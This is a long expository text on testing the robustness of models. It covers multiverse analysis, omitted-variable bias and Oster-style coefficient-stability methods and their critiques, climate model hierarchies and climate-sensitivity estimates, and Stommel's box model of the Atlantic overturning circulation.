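*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to multiverse analysis for researchers in any field. Its five steps are to decide what to test, define the set of analyses, run them, plot the results and interpret them. Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Short and colleagues distinguish between defensible and equivalent analyses, which earlier work often conflated. An analysis is defensible if a reviewer would accept it as the only one in a paper. Two defensible analyses are equivalent only if they are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. For example, psychologists often score a memory test by the proportion of correct answers, or by a measure that corrects for a tendency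 to say yes. Reviewers accept both scores, but they aren't equivalent because they measure different things.

The guide recommends a wide set of merely defensible analyses for researchers who want to know why published results conflict, and a narrower set of equivalent analyses for those testing one effect. It also advises them to register the set before seeing any results, so that they can't pick a favourable set afterwards.

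Short and colleagues also warn that overlapping analyses can make a result look more robust than it is. If two rules for excluding people remove almost the same people, agreement between the two analyses adds very little evidence. They recommend measuring how similar the resulting data sets are and reporting this with the results. The same check would help with world models, because widenings that barely change the model's behaviour should not be counted as separate tests.

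### Options nobody listed

The person who lists the options can miss some. One remedy is to ask many teams to analyse the same data independently. Short and colleagues cite such projects in social psychology, brain imaging and sociology, in which the teams chose different methods and reached different results. Some of that disagreement arose because the teams interpreted the question differently, according to a reanalysis that Rohrer and colleagues describe.

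AI agents can replace the human teams, which makes it easy to repeat an analysis hundreds of times. But copies of one model have the same training and may tend to use the same few methods, so a hundred runs could cover a narrower range of choices than ten human teams with different backgrounds. Using different models and instructions should help, but the number of distinct, defensible analyses is a better measure of coverage than the number of runs. Researchers also need to report every run, because AI agents make it easier to keep trying until one produces the desired result.

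Adding more analysts, human or artificial, can only add choices about how to analyze the data they receive. No analyst can control for a variable that nobody recorded.

Sometimes data can't reveal an effect because everyone in them has been exposed to its cause. Haidt argues on the blog After Babel that social media may have harmed a whole generation, including teenagers who don't use it. A girl who quits alone may lose touch with her friends, even if they would all be better off without it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that social media lowers the well-being of users and non-users equally, because teenagers stop meeting in person. A survey of that generation would show no effect, and the specification curve would stay flat at zero however researchers changed the questionnaire, the exclusions or the control variables. To detect the harm, they would need data from a time or place in which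 teenagers still met.

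## What a stable estimate says about variables nobody measured

Researchers need an extra assumption to argue, as they often do, that variables they never recorded would hardly change an estimate because the variables they did record hardly changed it. Working out how much bias a single omitted variable causes shows where that assumption comes in.

### The bias from one omitted variable

In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer imagined a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and concludes that bird droppings increase yields. Another farmer looks at the same data and gives the credit to moderate shade. Leamer then wrote down a model of a farm on which yield depends on both fertiliser and light:

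yield = α + β × fertiliser + γ × light + other influences

The other influences are unrelated to fertiliser. Nobody measured the light, but on average it equals r₀ + r₁ × fertiliser. Substituting this into the first equation gives

average yield = (α + γr₀) + (β + γr₁) × fertiliser

A regression of yield on fertiliser alone therefore estimates β + γr₁ instead of β. The bias is γr₁, the effect of light on yield multiplied by the difference in light that goes with one more unit of fertiliser. If each unit of fertiliser adds 0.3 to yield, each unit of light adds 1, and each extra unit of fertiliser goes with 0.2 more units of light, the estimate is 0.5 instead of 0.3. If the regression includes control variables, r₁ describes how light varies with fertiliser among fields where those controls are equal.

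The bias is zero only if γ or r₁ is zero. With more data, the estimate would become more precise but would still converge to 0.5.

### The random-draw assumption

Suppose an economist's estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.45 when she adds controls. The size of that fall depends on the values of γ and r₁ for the variables she added. Variables she hasn't measured may have different values, so the small fall doesn't show that controlling for them would also make little difference.

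*Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables* (Altonji, Elder and Taber, 2005) gives conditions under which the effect of controlling for measured variables indicates the effect of controlling for unmeasured ones. The main condition is that the measured variables are like a random draw from all the variables that affect the outcome. There must also be many variables, with none dominating, and a technical condition restricts how the measured and unmeasured ones are related. If an economist measured a random 50 of 100 relevant variables, and controlling for them lowered her estimate by 0.05, she could expect controlling for the other 50 to lower it by about another 0.05.

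Altonji and his co-authors studied whether Catholic high schools in the United States help their pupils to graduate, focusing on pupils who had attended a Catholic school in eighth grade. Of those who went on to a Catholic high school, 98 per cent graduated, compared with 88 per cent of those who moved to a public one. With controls for family background, earlier test scores and behaviour, the estimated effect was about 8 percentage points. It fell to 5 when they assumed that unmeasured variables influenced the choice of school as strongly as measured ones. The unmeasured influence would have had to be 3.55 times as strong as the measured one to explain the whole effect. For college attendance, the same assumption reduced the estimate from 15 points to 2 or 3, and an unmeasured influence only 1.43 times as strong as the measured one would have explained the whole effect.

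Altonji and colleagues did not take the random draw literally, because they saw the contents of large surveys as a compromise among many purposes rather than a list designed to remove one particular bias. But they thought unmeasured variables were probably less of a threat than measured ones, partly because researchers pick controls they expect to matter, and partly because events during high school affect graduation but cannot affect the earlier choice of school. They therefore treated equal influence as the worst case and 5 points as a lower bound, although sampling error meant that even this bound could be zero.

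This reasoning suits a survey with dozens of questions about family and school. It is much weaker when the most important influence is also the hardest to measure, because the measured variables then affect the estimate less than the unmeasured ones would.

### Scaling by what the controls explain

The size of the fall also depends on how many of the relevant variables the controls capture. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, showed how to allow for this with R², the share of the outcome's variation that a regression explains. Let *b*₀ and *R*₀ be the estimate and R² without controls, and *b*₁ and *R*₁ the same figures with controls. *R*max is the R² that the regression would have if it included the unmeasured variables too. The corrected estimate is approximately

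*b*₁ − δ × (*b*₀ − *b*₁) × (*R*max − *R*₁) / (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

The number δ states how strongly the unmeasured variables are related to the cause, relative to the measured ones. Setting δ to 1 makes the two equally strong. The final fraction compares what remains unexplained with what the controls explained. In the next table, δ is 1 and the full set of variables explains everything, so *R*max is also 1:

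| | Informative controls | Uninformative controls |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate without controls | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Estimate with controls | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| R² without controls | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| R² with controls | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Correction | 0.05 × 0.70/0.20 = 0.175 | 0.05 × 0.89/0.01 = 4.45 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.275 | −4.0 |
| δ that would make the effect zero | 2.6 | 0.1 |

The estimate moved by the same amount in both cases. In the first, the controls explained a fair part of the outcome, so the small movement is somewhat reassuring. In the second, they explained almost none of it, and the estimate moved little because the economist had barely tested it.

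The figure of −4.0 is not credible. With these numbers, an effect that large would produce 6.4 times as much variation as the outcome has, and the unmeasured variables would have to cancel most of it. Oster (2016), in a manuscript of the same article, warned against using the approximation directly as an estimator. The approximation is exact only if δ is 1 and the controls matter in the same proportions for the cause as for the outcome. It is mainly useful for showing when a stable estimate is weak evidence about unmeasured variables.

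Oster examined 76 results from 27 papers in leading economics journals. All the papers appealed to stable estimates, but only two mentioned how much the controls explained. Among the 45 results that moved towards zero when controls were added, only 30 per cent would have survived a δ of 1 with an *R*max of 1.

*Synthesizing the Counterfactual* (2026), a study of palliative care and depression in spouses, still makes the mistake. It calls its result "Very Robust" but reports an R² of 0.45 both before and after adding controls, so to two decimal places the controls explained no additional variance. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, avoids the mistake. It first checks that its controls raise R² from 0.025 to 0.130, and only then reports that a δ of 6.0 would be needed to remove one of its main associations.

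### How much could a full set of variables explain?

An *R*max of 1 is often too high, because measurement error and chance make part of most outcomes unpredictable. Oster looked for a more realistic value in randomised experiments, where omitted variables should cause little bias. At least 90 per cent of the experimental results survived when *R*max was set to 1.3 times the R² with controls, and many economists adopted 1.3 as a rule of thumb.

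In the table's first case, the rule gives a corrected estimate of about 0.43. In the second, it gives 0.285 instead of −4.0. The rule is thus very lenient when the controls are uninformative. If they bring R² to 0.11, it assumes that all the unmeasured variables together would add only another 0.033.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) estimates a trend in people's votes on language models' answers and reports results for several values of *R*max. Controls reduce the trend from 1.71 to 1.57 percentage points a month and raise R² from 0.001 to 0.020. With the 1.3 rule, δ would have to be 35.9 to remove the trend, but with an *R*max of 0.10, a δ of 2.7 would do so. By the same formula, a δ of 1 would be enough if a full set of variables could explain just under a quarter of the variation. Individual votes are hard to predict, so a full set may not explain that much, but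 a reader who saw only the 35.9 would not know to consider the possibility.

Oster also tested the method on data with a known answer. Using survey data on wages, she estimated the effect of education while controlling for eight background variables, treated that estimate as the truth, and then hid up to six of the variables at a time. Given the right *R*max, the range of estimates for δ between 0 and 1 included the truth in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent for the ordinary confidence interval. In a second test, she applied the method to five claims about mothers' behaviour and children's health or IQ, and it correctly identified the two that outside evidence supported.

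These are good results, but a survey had recorded every variable hidden in the wage test. The test is less informative about influences that nobody has thought of or knows how to measure.

### Controls that mislead

A control may measure the right variable badly. Jörn-Steffen Pischke and Hannes Schwandt drew attention to this problem, and Oster credits their work with motivating one of her examples. Suppose that education raises wages by 0.2, ability raises them by 0.6, and nothing else affects them. Suppose also that education and ability each have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.5. Without controls, the estimated effect of education is 0.50. Controlling for a perfect measure of ability would reduce the estimate to the true 0.20. But if only 21 per cent of the variation in an ability test is signal and the rest is random noise, controlling for the test reduces the estimate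 only to 0.45.

In this example, Oster's formula recovers the true 0.20 from the noisy test if *R*max is correctly set to 1, whereas the 1.3 rule would give 0.35. Pischke and Schwandt later developed another remedy with Zhuan Pei, which is to make the badly measured variable the outcome. Regressing the test score on education gives 0.5, just as regressing ability itself would, because random noise in an outcome makes an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi (2019) formally linked this approach to Oster's in *Comments on “Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability”*.

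Biases can also cancel. The political scientist Kevin Clarke argued in 2005 that adding a relevant control can make an estimate worse if other relevant variables are still missing. Suppose the true effect is 0.50, one omitted variable pushes the estimate up by 0.30, and another, unrelated to the first, pushes it down by 0.30. The estimate is then right by luck, and controlling for the first variable alone lowers it to 0.20.

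Cancellation can create false stability too. If a researcher adds two such variables at once, the estimate stays at 0.50 even if they explain much of the outcome. Oster's formula then makes no correction, because there is no movement to scale up. Yet each variable carried a bias of 0.3, and a third might have nothing to cancel it. Adding the controls one at a time would reveal the cancellation. Altonji and his co-authors mention perfect cancellation in a footnote and dismiss it as not very interesting, but partial cancellation is more likely and can mislead just as well.

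Other controls create bias. Controlling for a mediator, a variable through which the cause works, hides part of the effect. Closeness to parents might be a mediator in the studies of teenagers and screens. Altonji and colleagues left pupils' expectations about their education out of their models because a Catholic school might raise those expectations. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* repeats some of its calculations without controls for the conversation, because those controls can depend on the model's earlier answers.

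A collider is a variable that both the cause and the outcome affect. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, fatigue was a collider because inflammation and depression both produced it. For a simpler case, suppose that how often a dam's gates open has no effect on flood damage, but that people complain about both. If complaints equal gate openings plus damage plus random noise, each with a variance of 1, the estimated effect of gate openings on damage is correctly zero without controls, but −0.5 when complaints are controlled. Among towns with the same number of complaints, those with more gate openings tend to have had less damage, since otherwise people would have complained more.

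Oster's formula makes this worse. Controlling for complaints raises R² from 0 to 0.5, so complaints look like an informative control. With δ and *R*max both set to 1, the formula treats the movement from 0 to −0.5 as removing half the bias and gives a corrected estimate of −1.0. As with fatigue, nothing in the regression output would reveal the mistake.

### Controls correlated with what is missing

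Oster's derivation assumes that the controls are uncorrelated with the omitted variables. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, give the example of a wage regression that controls for parents' education but lacks a measure of ability, and few people would claim that those two variables are uncorrelated.

Oster responded by redefining the omitted variable as the part of ability that parents' education does not predict. The algebra then works, but δ now compares only this part of ability with the combination of parents' education and everything it shares with ability.

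In a companion paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025) asked what δ would be if researchers observed a randomly chosen half of the variables. It should be close to 1. They proved that when variables are correlated, δ can instead approach any number as the number of variables grows. They also took 22 variables from a study of life on the American frontier, treated them as the complete set, and calculated δ for every way of hiding a given number of them. With half hidden, δ varied widely. It also tended to be larger when fewer variables were hidden, the opposite of what it is meant to show. These results remove the reason for treating a δ of 1 as a natural pass mark.

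Their own measure, *r*, is the variation in the cause due to the unmeasured variables divided by the variation due to the measured ones, with both expressed as standard deviations. It lets the controls be correlated with the omitted variables in any way and requires no *R*max. An estimate could be entirely due to omitted variables once *r* reaches

√[*P* / (*Q*/(1 − *Q*) + *P*)]

*Q* is the share of the cause's variation that the controls explain. *P* is the share of the outcome's remaining variation that the cause explains once the controls are in the regression. If *Q* is 0.20 and *P* is 0.10, the result is about 0.53, so unmeasured variables with about half the influence of the measured ones could account for the whole estimate.

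This is a demanding test, since it lets the omitted variables affect the outcome by any amount. The answer is always below 1, so 1 cannot be the pass mark here. Diegert and colleagues suggest comparing it with the influence of each measured control relative to the others, but they acknowledge that an omitted variable could be stronger than any of these. The frontier study had used Oster's method to argue that omitted variables did not matter. When Diegert and colleagues applied their own methods to it, the findings about elections and property taxes held up, but those based on questionnaires were often fragile.

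### An effect that changes sign without passing zero

Economists who use Oster's method usually report the δ that would make the effect exactly zero. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) showed that a much smaller δ can make the effect negative.

Their main example is a study of 229 German towns, which found that the Nazi party gained more members where there were more clubs and associations. The data are consistent with a negative effect once δ reaches 0.586, even though making the effect exactly zero would require a δ of −32, a value that makes the finding look very safe. This is possible because the exact version of Oster's correction is a cubic equation, so one value of δ can have up to three solutions, and a solution can jump from large positive values to negative ones without passing through zero.

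The jump occurs because the method allows an omitted variable to predict almost all the remaining variation in the cause. The regression can then barely separate their effects, and the bias can be enormous. Near a δ of 1, small changes in δ can greatly change the results. The original estimate for the German towns was 0.17, and the usual approximation corrects it to 0.53. The exact equation gives −0.09 or 1.89 at a δ of 1, with another solution of −18.66 at 0.99 and 15.64 at 1.01. Masten and Poirier proved that, unless the researcher limits the size of the bias, a δ of 1 or less is always enough to allow a change of sign.

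A defender can reply that −18.66 is implausible. Oster's manuscript already suggested choosing the solution closest to the original estimate if the researcher is willing to assume that the bias is fairly small. This is reasonable when common sense rules out the extreme values, but it assumes part of what the test is supposed to establish. As a compromise, Masten and Poirier state a limit on the bias openly. If the bias in the German study is at most twice the estimate, and *R*max follows the 1.3 rule, the estimate keeps its sign up to a δ of 2.8. With the same limit and an *R*max of 1, it keeps its sign only up to 0.68.

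They also re-examined 58 published applications. In more than half, the reported δ was a valid guide to the sign only if the researchers already knew it. The paper's May 2026 version collects other objections. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett showed that δ is still 1 when an omitted variable is ten times as strongly related to both the cause and the outcome as the control is. Deepankar Basu showed that an *R*max of 1 is not always the most cautious choice.

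Economists still use the method despite the criticism. Diegert and colleagues found 19 papers from 2024 and 2025 in the top five economics journals that discuss Oster's results, and 12 of them calculate the figures. The objections do not justify returning to the older habit of checking only whether the estimate moved, because that requires the even stronger assumption that how much the controls explain does not matter.

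### Leamer's bias matrix

Leamer had reached a bleaker conclusion in 1983. He treated the biases in a regression's coefficients as random draws with an average of zero and a covariance matrix *M*, which describes their likely size. The total uncertainty is then *S* + *M*, where *S* is the matrix of ordinary sampling uncertainty. The estimates change only if the researcher knows the direction of the bias.

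Suppose a single coefficient has a standard error of 0.05 and a bias with a standard deviation of 0.2. The total uncertainty is √(0.05² + 0.2²), about 0.206. Four times as much data would halve the standard error but reduce the total only to 0.202. Leamer compared this to measuring the width of a coin by asking more and more volunteers to use rulers, when the researcher needs a micrometer. Randomising the treatment makes *M* small, though he insisted that no experiment makes it exactly zero.

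*M* has to come from outside the data. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer wrote that the data "contain no information about the size of the bias". With one omitted variable, the data determine only the sum β + γr₁, where β is the true effect and γr₁ is the bias. If that sum is 0.45, a true effect of 0.45 with no bias fits perfectly, and so does an effect of −4.0 with a bias of 4.45. Adding controls gives a new sum, but the data still can't separate the effect from the bias due to variables that remain omitted.

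Researchers can use coefficient-stability methods to learn about the bias from the data, but only by assuming that unmeasured variables resemble measured ones to a stated degree, an assumption the data cannot check. Oster's version also needs a limit on how much the unmeasured variables could explain. With these methods, researchers no longer have to guess the size of the bias directly, but they have to judge how the measured variables came to be chosen.

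That judgement can be easier to defend. Readers can look up how a national survey chose its questions and decide whether the answers resemble a broad sample of what matters. For whole models, the same assumption would require the variables modellers have added to resemble those they have not. The dam engineers' first additions, snowmelt and jammed gates, were nothing like a random sample of everything that could flood a home.

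## Climate models from simple to complex

Climate scientists have been adding processes to their models for sixty years. They choose the additions for physical reasons, so these are not a random sample either. But climate scientists also keep their small models after building bigger ones, and compare the two. A model hierarchy is a series of models of one system, from very simple to very detailed, studied together. Schneider and Dickinson introduced the idea to climate science in 1974, according to *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019). The main kinds of model, starting with the simplest, are:

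- Energy-balance models calculate temperature from the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. They treat the planet as a single point, or as a line from equator to pole.
- Single-column models represent one column of air from the ground up, with its radiation, moisture and rising currents.
- Idealised planets have a three-dimensional atmosphere but a simplified surface. An "aquaplanet", for example, has ocean everywhere and no land.
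- Models of intermediate complexity simplify the motion of air and water, so they can run for many thousands of years.
- Earth system models represent the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice in detail, along with cycles such as that of carbon.

The order from simple to complex is only rough. *Climate Modelling of Mass-Extinction Events* (2009) points out that models of intermediate complexity often include more components of the climate than detailed models do, so a model can have a wide scope and little detail, or the reverse. *A perspective on climate model hierarchies* (Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2017) replaces the single order with six separate scales, for fluid motion, rotation, ocean, surface, convection (the rising of warm air) and radiation. Each scale has four or five settings, which gives 6,400 combinations. When two of these models are compared, often neither is clearly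 more realistic.

### Adding a mechanism and taking it away

Isaac Held, an atmospheric theorist, argued for this approach in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005). Biologists can study bacteria, fruit flies and mice before they study people, and much of what they learn carries over because these organisms share ancestors. Climate scientists have only one Earth and must build the simpler versions themselves. Held wanted them to agree on a few "elegant" models, each only as elaborate as needed to capture one source of complexity. He expected faster computers to make the detailed simulations of 2005 obsolete, but thought a simple model that everybody understood would keep its value.

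Researchers can trace a result through the series by removing the mechanism they think causes it. Jeevanjee and colleagues call this a mechanism-denial experiment. For example, the Arctic warms faster than the rest of the planet, and one explanation is that melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight. But the poles of an aquaplanet with no ice still warm faster, so ice is not necessary for the effect. In a mechanism-affirmation experiment, researchers check whether a mechanism produces the same result in models of very different complexity. One slow oscillation in the winds of the Southern Hemisphere looks much the same in a dry model, a simplified moist model and a comprehensive one.

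Removing parts from a model can show what produces a number, whereas adding parts until the output settles shows only whether the number has moved. The dam engineers could have run a denial experiment by removing the controller from their third model and comparing the results. They would have seen how much drier the controller keeps the meadow, and someone might then have asked whether the drier land would attract residents.

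However, researchers can switch off only mechanisms that the model contains. Jeevanjee and colleagues warn that every model in the series may lack something crucial. For instance, many detailed models do not let ozone respond to warming, although this response probably affects how winds change. Models can also share an error, such as a second band of tropical rain that does not exist in reality. Before trusting a projection, Jeevanjee and colleagues want agreement between models, reasons to think the models suit the purpose, and an understanding of the physics involved.

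### Doubled carbon dioxide, by hand

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The simplest energy-balance model, given in *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020), is a single equation:

*c* × d*T*/d*t* = *R*ᵢ − *R*ₒ

*T* is the temperature, *c* the planet's capacity to store heat, *R*ᵢ the sunlight it absorbs and *R*ₒ the heat it radiates to space. The temperature stops changing when the last two are equal. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre. A perfect radiator emits σ*T*⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so the two balance at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. (This is the temperature of the planet as seen from space. Greenhouse gases keep the ground about 33 degrees warmer.)

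Around this temperature, each degree of warming increases the outgoing heat by 4σ*T*³, or 3.8 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the outgoing heat by about 3.9 watts per square metre, so the planet has to warm by 3.9/3.8, or about 1 °C, to restore the balance. More careful calculations of how heat escapes through the atmosphere give about 3.2 instead of 3.8, which raises the warming to 1.2 °C.

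The next model adds one feedback. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, write the energy balance as *R* = *F* + λ*T*, where *F* is the initial imbalance from the added carbon dioxide, *T* is now the warming, and λ is the change in the balance for each degree of warming. When *R* returns to zero, the warming is −*F*/λ. Without feedbacks, λ is −3.2. Water vapour raises λ by about 1.3, to −1.9, after allowing for a related change in how temperature falls with height. This increases the warming to 2.1 °C.

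The same equation can take in more feedbacks. These are rounded values from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research:

| Processes in the calculation | λ | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Heat radiated to space | −3.2 | 1.2 °C |
| The same, with water vapour | −1.9 | 2.1 °C |
| The same, with melting snow and ice | −1.55 | 2.5 °C |
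| The same, with clouds | −1.15 | 3.4 °C |

Clouds, the last process added, contribute 0.9 °C, slightly more than water vapour does, although their feedback is less than a third as strong. If we had added them straight after the first row, they would have contributed only 0.2 °C. The effect of a process depends on what the model already contains, because each feedback also amplifies the warming caused by the others. A process that barely changes the output of a small model may therefore matter a great deal in a larger one. The total also becomes very sensitive to the strength of the cloud feedback. If that were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the total would be 2.7 °C, and at 0.7 it would be 4.6 °C.

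### Fifty years of additions

In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a single-column model to make the first widely accepted estimate of how much doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface. The warming was 1.3 °C when they fixed the amount of water vapour, and 2.4 °C when they let the vapour increase with temperature so that relative humidity stayed the same.

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, reviewed three-dimensional models from two research groups. The models added winds, geography, and snow and ice that could melt. The panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3 °C of warming, give or take 1.5 °C. It also searched for overlooked physical effects that could make the warming negligible, and found none.

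Modellers have since added circulating oceans, airborne particles, vegetation, chemistry and the carbon cycle. The IPCC's likely range in 2013 was still 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the range to between 2.5 and 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

This is an impressive record for a single number, but Charney's range is wide. Its top is three times its bottom, so a new process could change the estimate considerably without moving it outside the range. The narrower claim that warming will not be negligible has better support, because anyone can follow the physics behind it. The water-vapour feedback appears in the hand calculation, in Manabe and Wetherald's column model and in the largest models. Even so, this agreement does not prove that the simplest model follows from the most complex ones. *Reduction Methods in Climate Dynamics* (2022) notes that a rigorous justification of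 climate sensitivity would have to derive the one-line energy balance from the behaviour of a full Earth system model.

Four decades of added processes also did little to narrow the range, partly because much of the spread already appears in simple models. Jeevanjee and colleagues report that the spread does not shrink when researchers switch off the models' formulas for convection or replace the continents with ocean. In a still simpler set-up, a patch of non-rotating atmosphere with no geography, changing the size of the patch could alone change the sensitivity by a factor of two. Adding forests and chemistry to a model does not help much if the main difficulty is modeling how moist air rises and forms clouds.

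### Hotter models from better clouds

Modelling centres run the same experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose fifth and sixth phases are called CMIP5 and CMIP6. To measure sensitivity, they quadruple carbon dioxide at once and run each model for 150 years. Zelinka and colleagues plotted each year's energy imbalance against that year's warming and fitted a straight line, whose slope is λ. They read the final warming from the point where the line reaches zero imbalance, then halved it to get the warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

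| | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 28 | 27 |
| Lowest and highest sensitivity | 2.1 and 4.7 °C | 1.8 and 5.6 °C |
| Average sensitivity | 3.3 °C | 3.9 °C |
| Average feedback from low clouds | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Warming due to clouds outside the tropics | 0.1 °C | 0.4 °C |

Ten of the CMIP6 models had climate sensitivities above 4.5 °C, the top of the range in use since Charney. The increase in the spread was statistically significant, but the rise in the average was not. Flynn (2020) reports similar figures, with the average rising from 3.2 to 3.7 °C.

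Models in both phases included clouds, so by the definition of widening used for the dam, this was a change in detail rather than scope. Zelinka and colleagues think the most likely cause is the balance between ice and liquid. Many clouds over cool oceans contain ice crystals mixed with droplets that stay liquid below freezing. When the air warms, droplets replace some of the ice. They reflect more sunlight and fall out of the cloud more slowly, which reduces the warming. CMIP6 models appear to start with more liquid, in several cases because modellers had adjusted them to match observations. Their clouds therefore have less ice to convert and reduce the warming less.

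The increase of 0.12 in the low-cloud feedback is less than a tenth of the feedback from water vapour, but it would raise the warming in the last row of the hand calculation from 3.4 to 3.8 °C.

The very highest values have an additional cause. Both the initial imbalance *F* and the feedback λ stayed within the range found in CMIP5. But the CMIP5 models with the strongest amplifying feedbacks also had the smallest *F*, which limited their sensitivity, while the CMIP6 models with the strongest feedbacks have an average *F*. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* attributes the wider range of sensitivity to this change in the correlation between *F* and λ. The old maximum of 4.7 °C therefore depended partly on a pattern across models that nobody had designed, and it disappeared when modellers improved one component.

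Making one component of a climate model more realistic does not guarantee a more realistic overall result. Zelinka and colleagues suggest that improving the simulated clouds might have exposed unknown errors in other feedbacks. Two errors in a climate model can offset each other and go unnoticed until someone corrects one, just as one omitted variable can cancel another in a regression.

### Evidence that does not come from the models

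In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity by combining several kinds of evidence rather than relying on the spread of the CMIP6 models. It used the warming measured since the nineteenth century, reconstructions of ancient climates, and evidence about individual feedbacks, including satellite observations of clouds. A very high sensitivity was hard to reconcile with all of these at once.

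Comparing models with measured warming is a useful test, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Cold Water on Hot Models* noted that many of the hottest models did relatively badly on it. Some of the hottest models did well, however. Zelinka and colleagues point out that the stronger cloud feedback acts mainly over the Southern Ocean, where the water carries heat downwards efficiently. The extra heat is slow to appear at the surface, so a model can have a high sensitivity and still match the past century.

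CESM2, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States, was one of the models that closely matched the historical record. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran it under the conditions of the last ice age. It simulated a world more than 11 °C colder than the pre-industrial one, while geological evidence indicates a difference of 5 to 7 °C. This simulation exposed a fault that comparison with the historical record had not, because it tested the model far from the conditions for which its developers had tuned it.

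Recent estimates of climate sensitivity still centre on about 3 °C, though the upper end is disputed. One way to use observations is to find a feature of natural temperature fluctuations that correlates with sensitivity across models, then measure that feature in the real record. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, examine one such relationship, which weakened between CMIP5 and CMIP6. They recovered part of the lost information by adding each model's response to carbon dioxide over a limited time, and their resulting estimate centred on 3.00 °C. The estimate uses observed temperatures, but it also assumes that the pattern in CMIP6 holds for the Earth, although the CMIP5 pattern did not hold in CMIP6.

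In a preprint, Gyuleva, Fischer, Knutti and Sippel argue that natural variability had held down the trend in surface temperatures, so estimates based on that trend were too low (reported in Connor, 2026, *Just when you thought it couldn’t get worse*).

### Two boxes of sea water

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The AMOC now moves about 17 million cubic metres of water per second, or 17 sverdrups (Sv). If it stopped, northern Europe would become much colder. Scientists have disputed for decades whether it could collapse, and what they disagree about has changed several times as they added more of the ocean to their models.

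In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel reduced the problem to two connected boxes of water. One stands for the warm, salty south and the other for the cold, fresh north. Cold makes the northern water denser and drives the flow, but freshness makes it lighter and opposes the flow. In a common simplified version, *x* is the opposing effect of the salt difference as a share of the driving effect of temperature. The flow is then

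*q* = 1 − *x*

in units of the flow that temperature alone would drive. Rain and rivers add fresh water to the north at a rate *f*. The flow replaces the lost salt at a rate of |*q*| × *x*, so the system is steady when

|1 − *x*| × *x* = *f*

As long as *x* is below 1, the left-hand side can never exceed ¼, which it reaches at *x* = ½. This is the most fresh water that the northward flow can cope with:

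| Fresh water *f* | Flow if the circulation is running | Flow if it has collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| 0.26 | No such state | −0.21 |

Between the last two rows, a small increase in fresh water changes the flow from half its full strength to a weak flow in the opposite direction. Bringing *f* back to 0.16 does not restore the earlier flow, because the collapsed state is stable there too. This happens because of the salt-advection feedback, in which a weaker flow brings less salt north, so the northern water becomes lighter and the flow weakens further.

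Stommel's box model of the AMOC has no wind, no Pacific and no atmosphere that can respond to changes in the ocean. *Quantification and interpretation of the climate variability record* (2021) argues that scientists who find a mechanism in a simple model must show that it also dominates in more complex ones. Showing this for the AMOC took more than sixty years.

### A collapse in a detailed model

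Models of intermediate complexity added realistic ocean basins and a simplified atmosphere. In 2005 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared eleven of them, slowly raising the supply of fresh water and then lowering it. Every model had a range of conditions in which the circulation could be running or collapsed, although the thresholds differed. This was good evidence that Stommel's result did not depend on having only two boxes.

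Such slow experiments took too much computing time to run in detailed models, so researchers instead added enormous amounts of fresh water, such as 1 Sv for fifty years. A circulation that stops under that much fresh water does not necessarily have a threshold. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) reports the first slow experiment in a detailed model of the kind used in CMIP. The experiment kept greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels and increased the fresh water by 0.0003 Sv a year for 2,200 years.

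The circulation weakened gradually until about model year 1,750. Over the next century it fell from 10 Sv to 2, while the fresh water increased by only 0.03 Sv. The circulation later reversed slightly. To check that the ocean's own feedbacks had caused the collapse, the team divided the loss of flow by the fresh water added over the same period. The ratio was 5.3 per year, compared with 0.36 in the experiment with 1 Sv and 1 in FAMOUS, a coarser model of the ocean and atmosphere that had collapsed in earlier work. In the new simulation, some European cities cooled by 5 to 15 °C.

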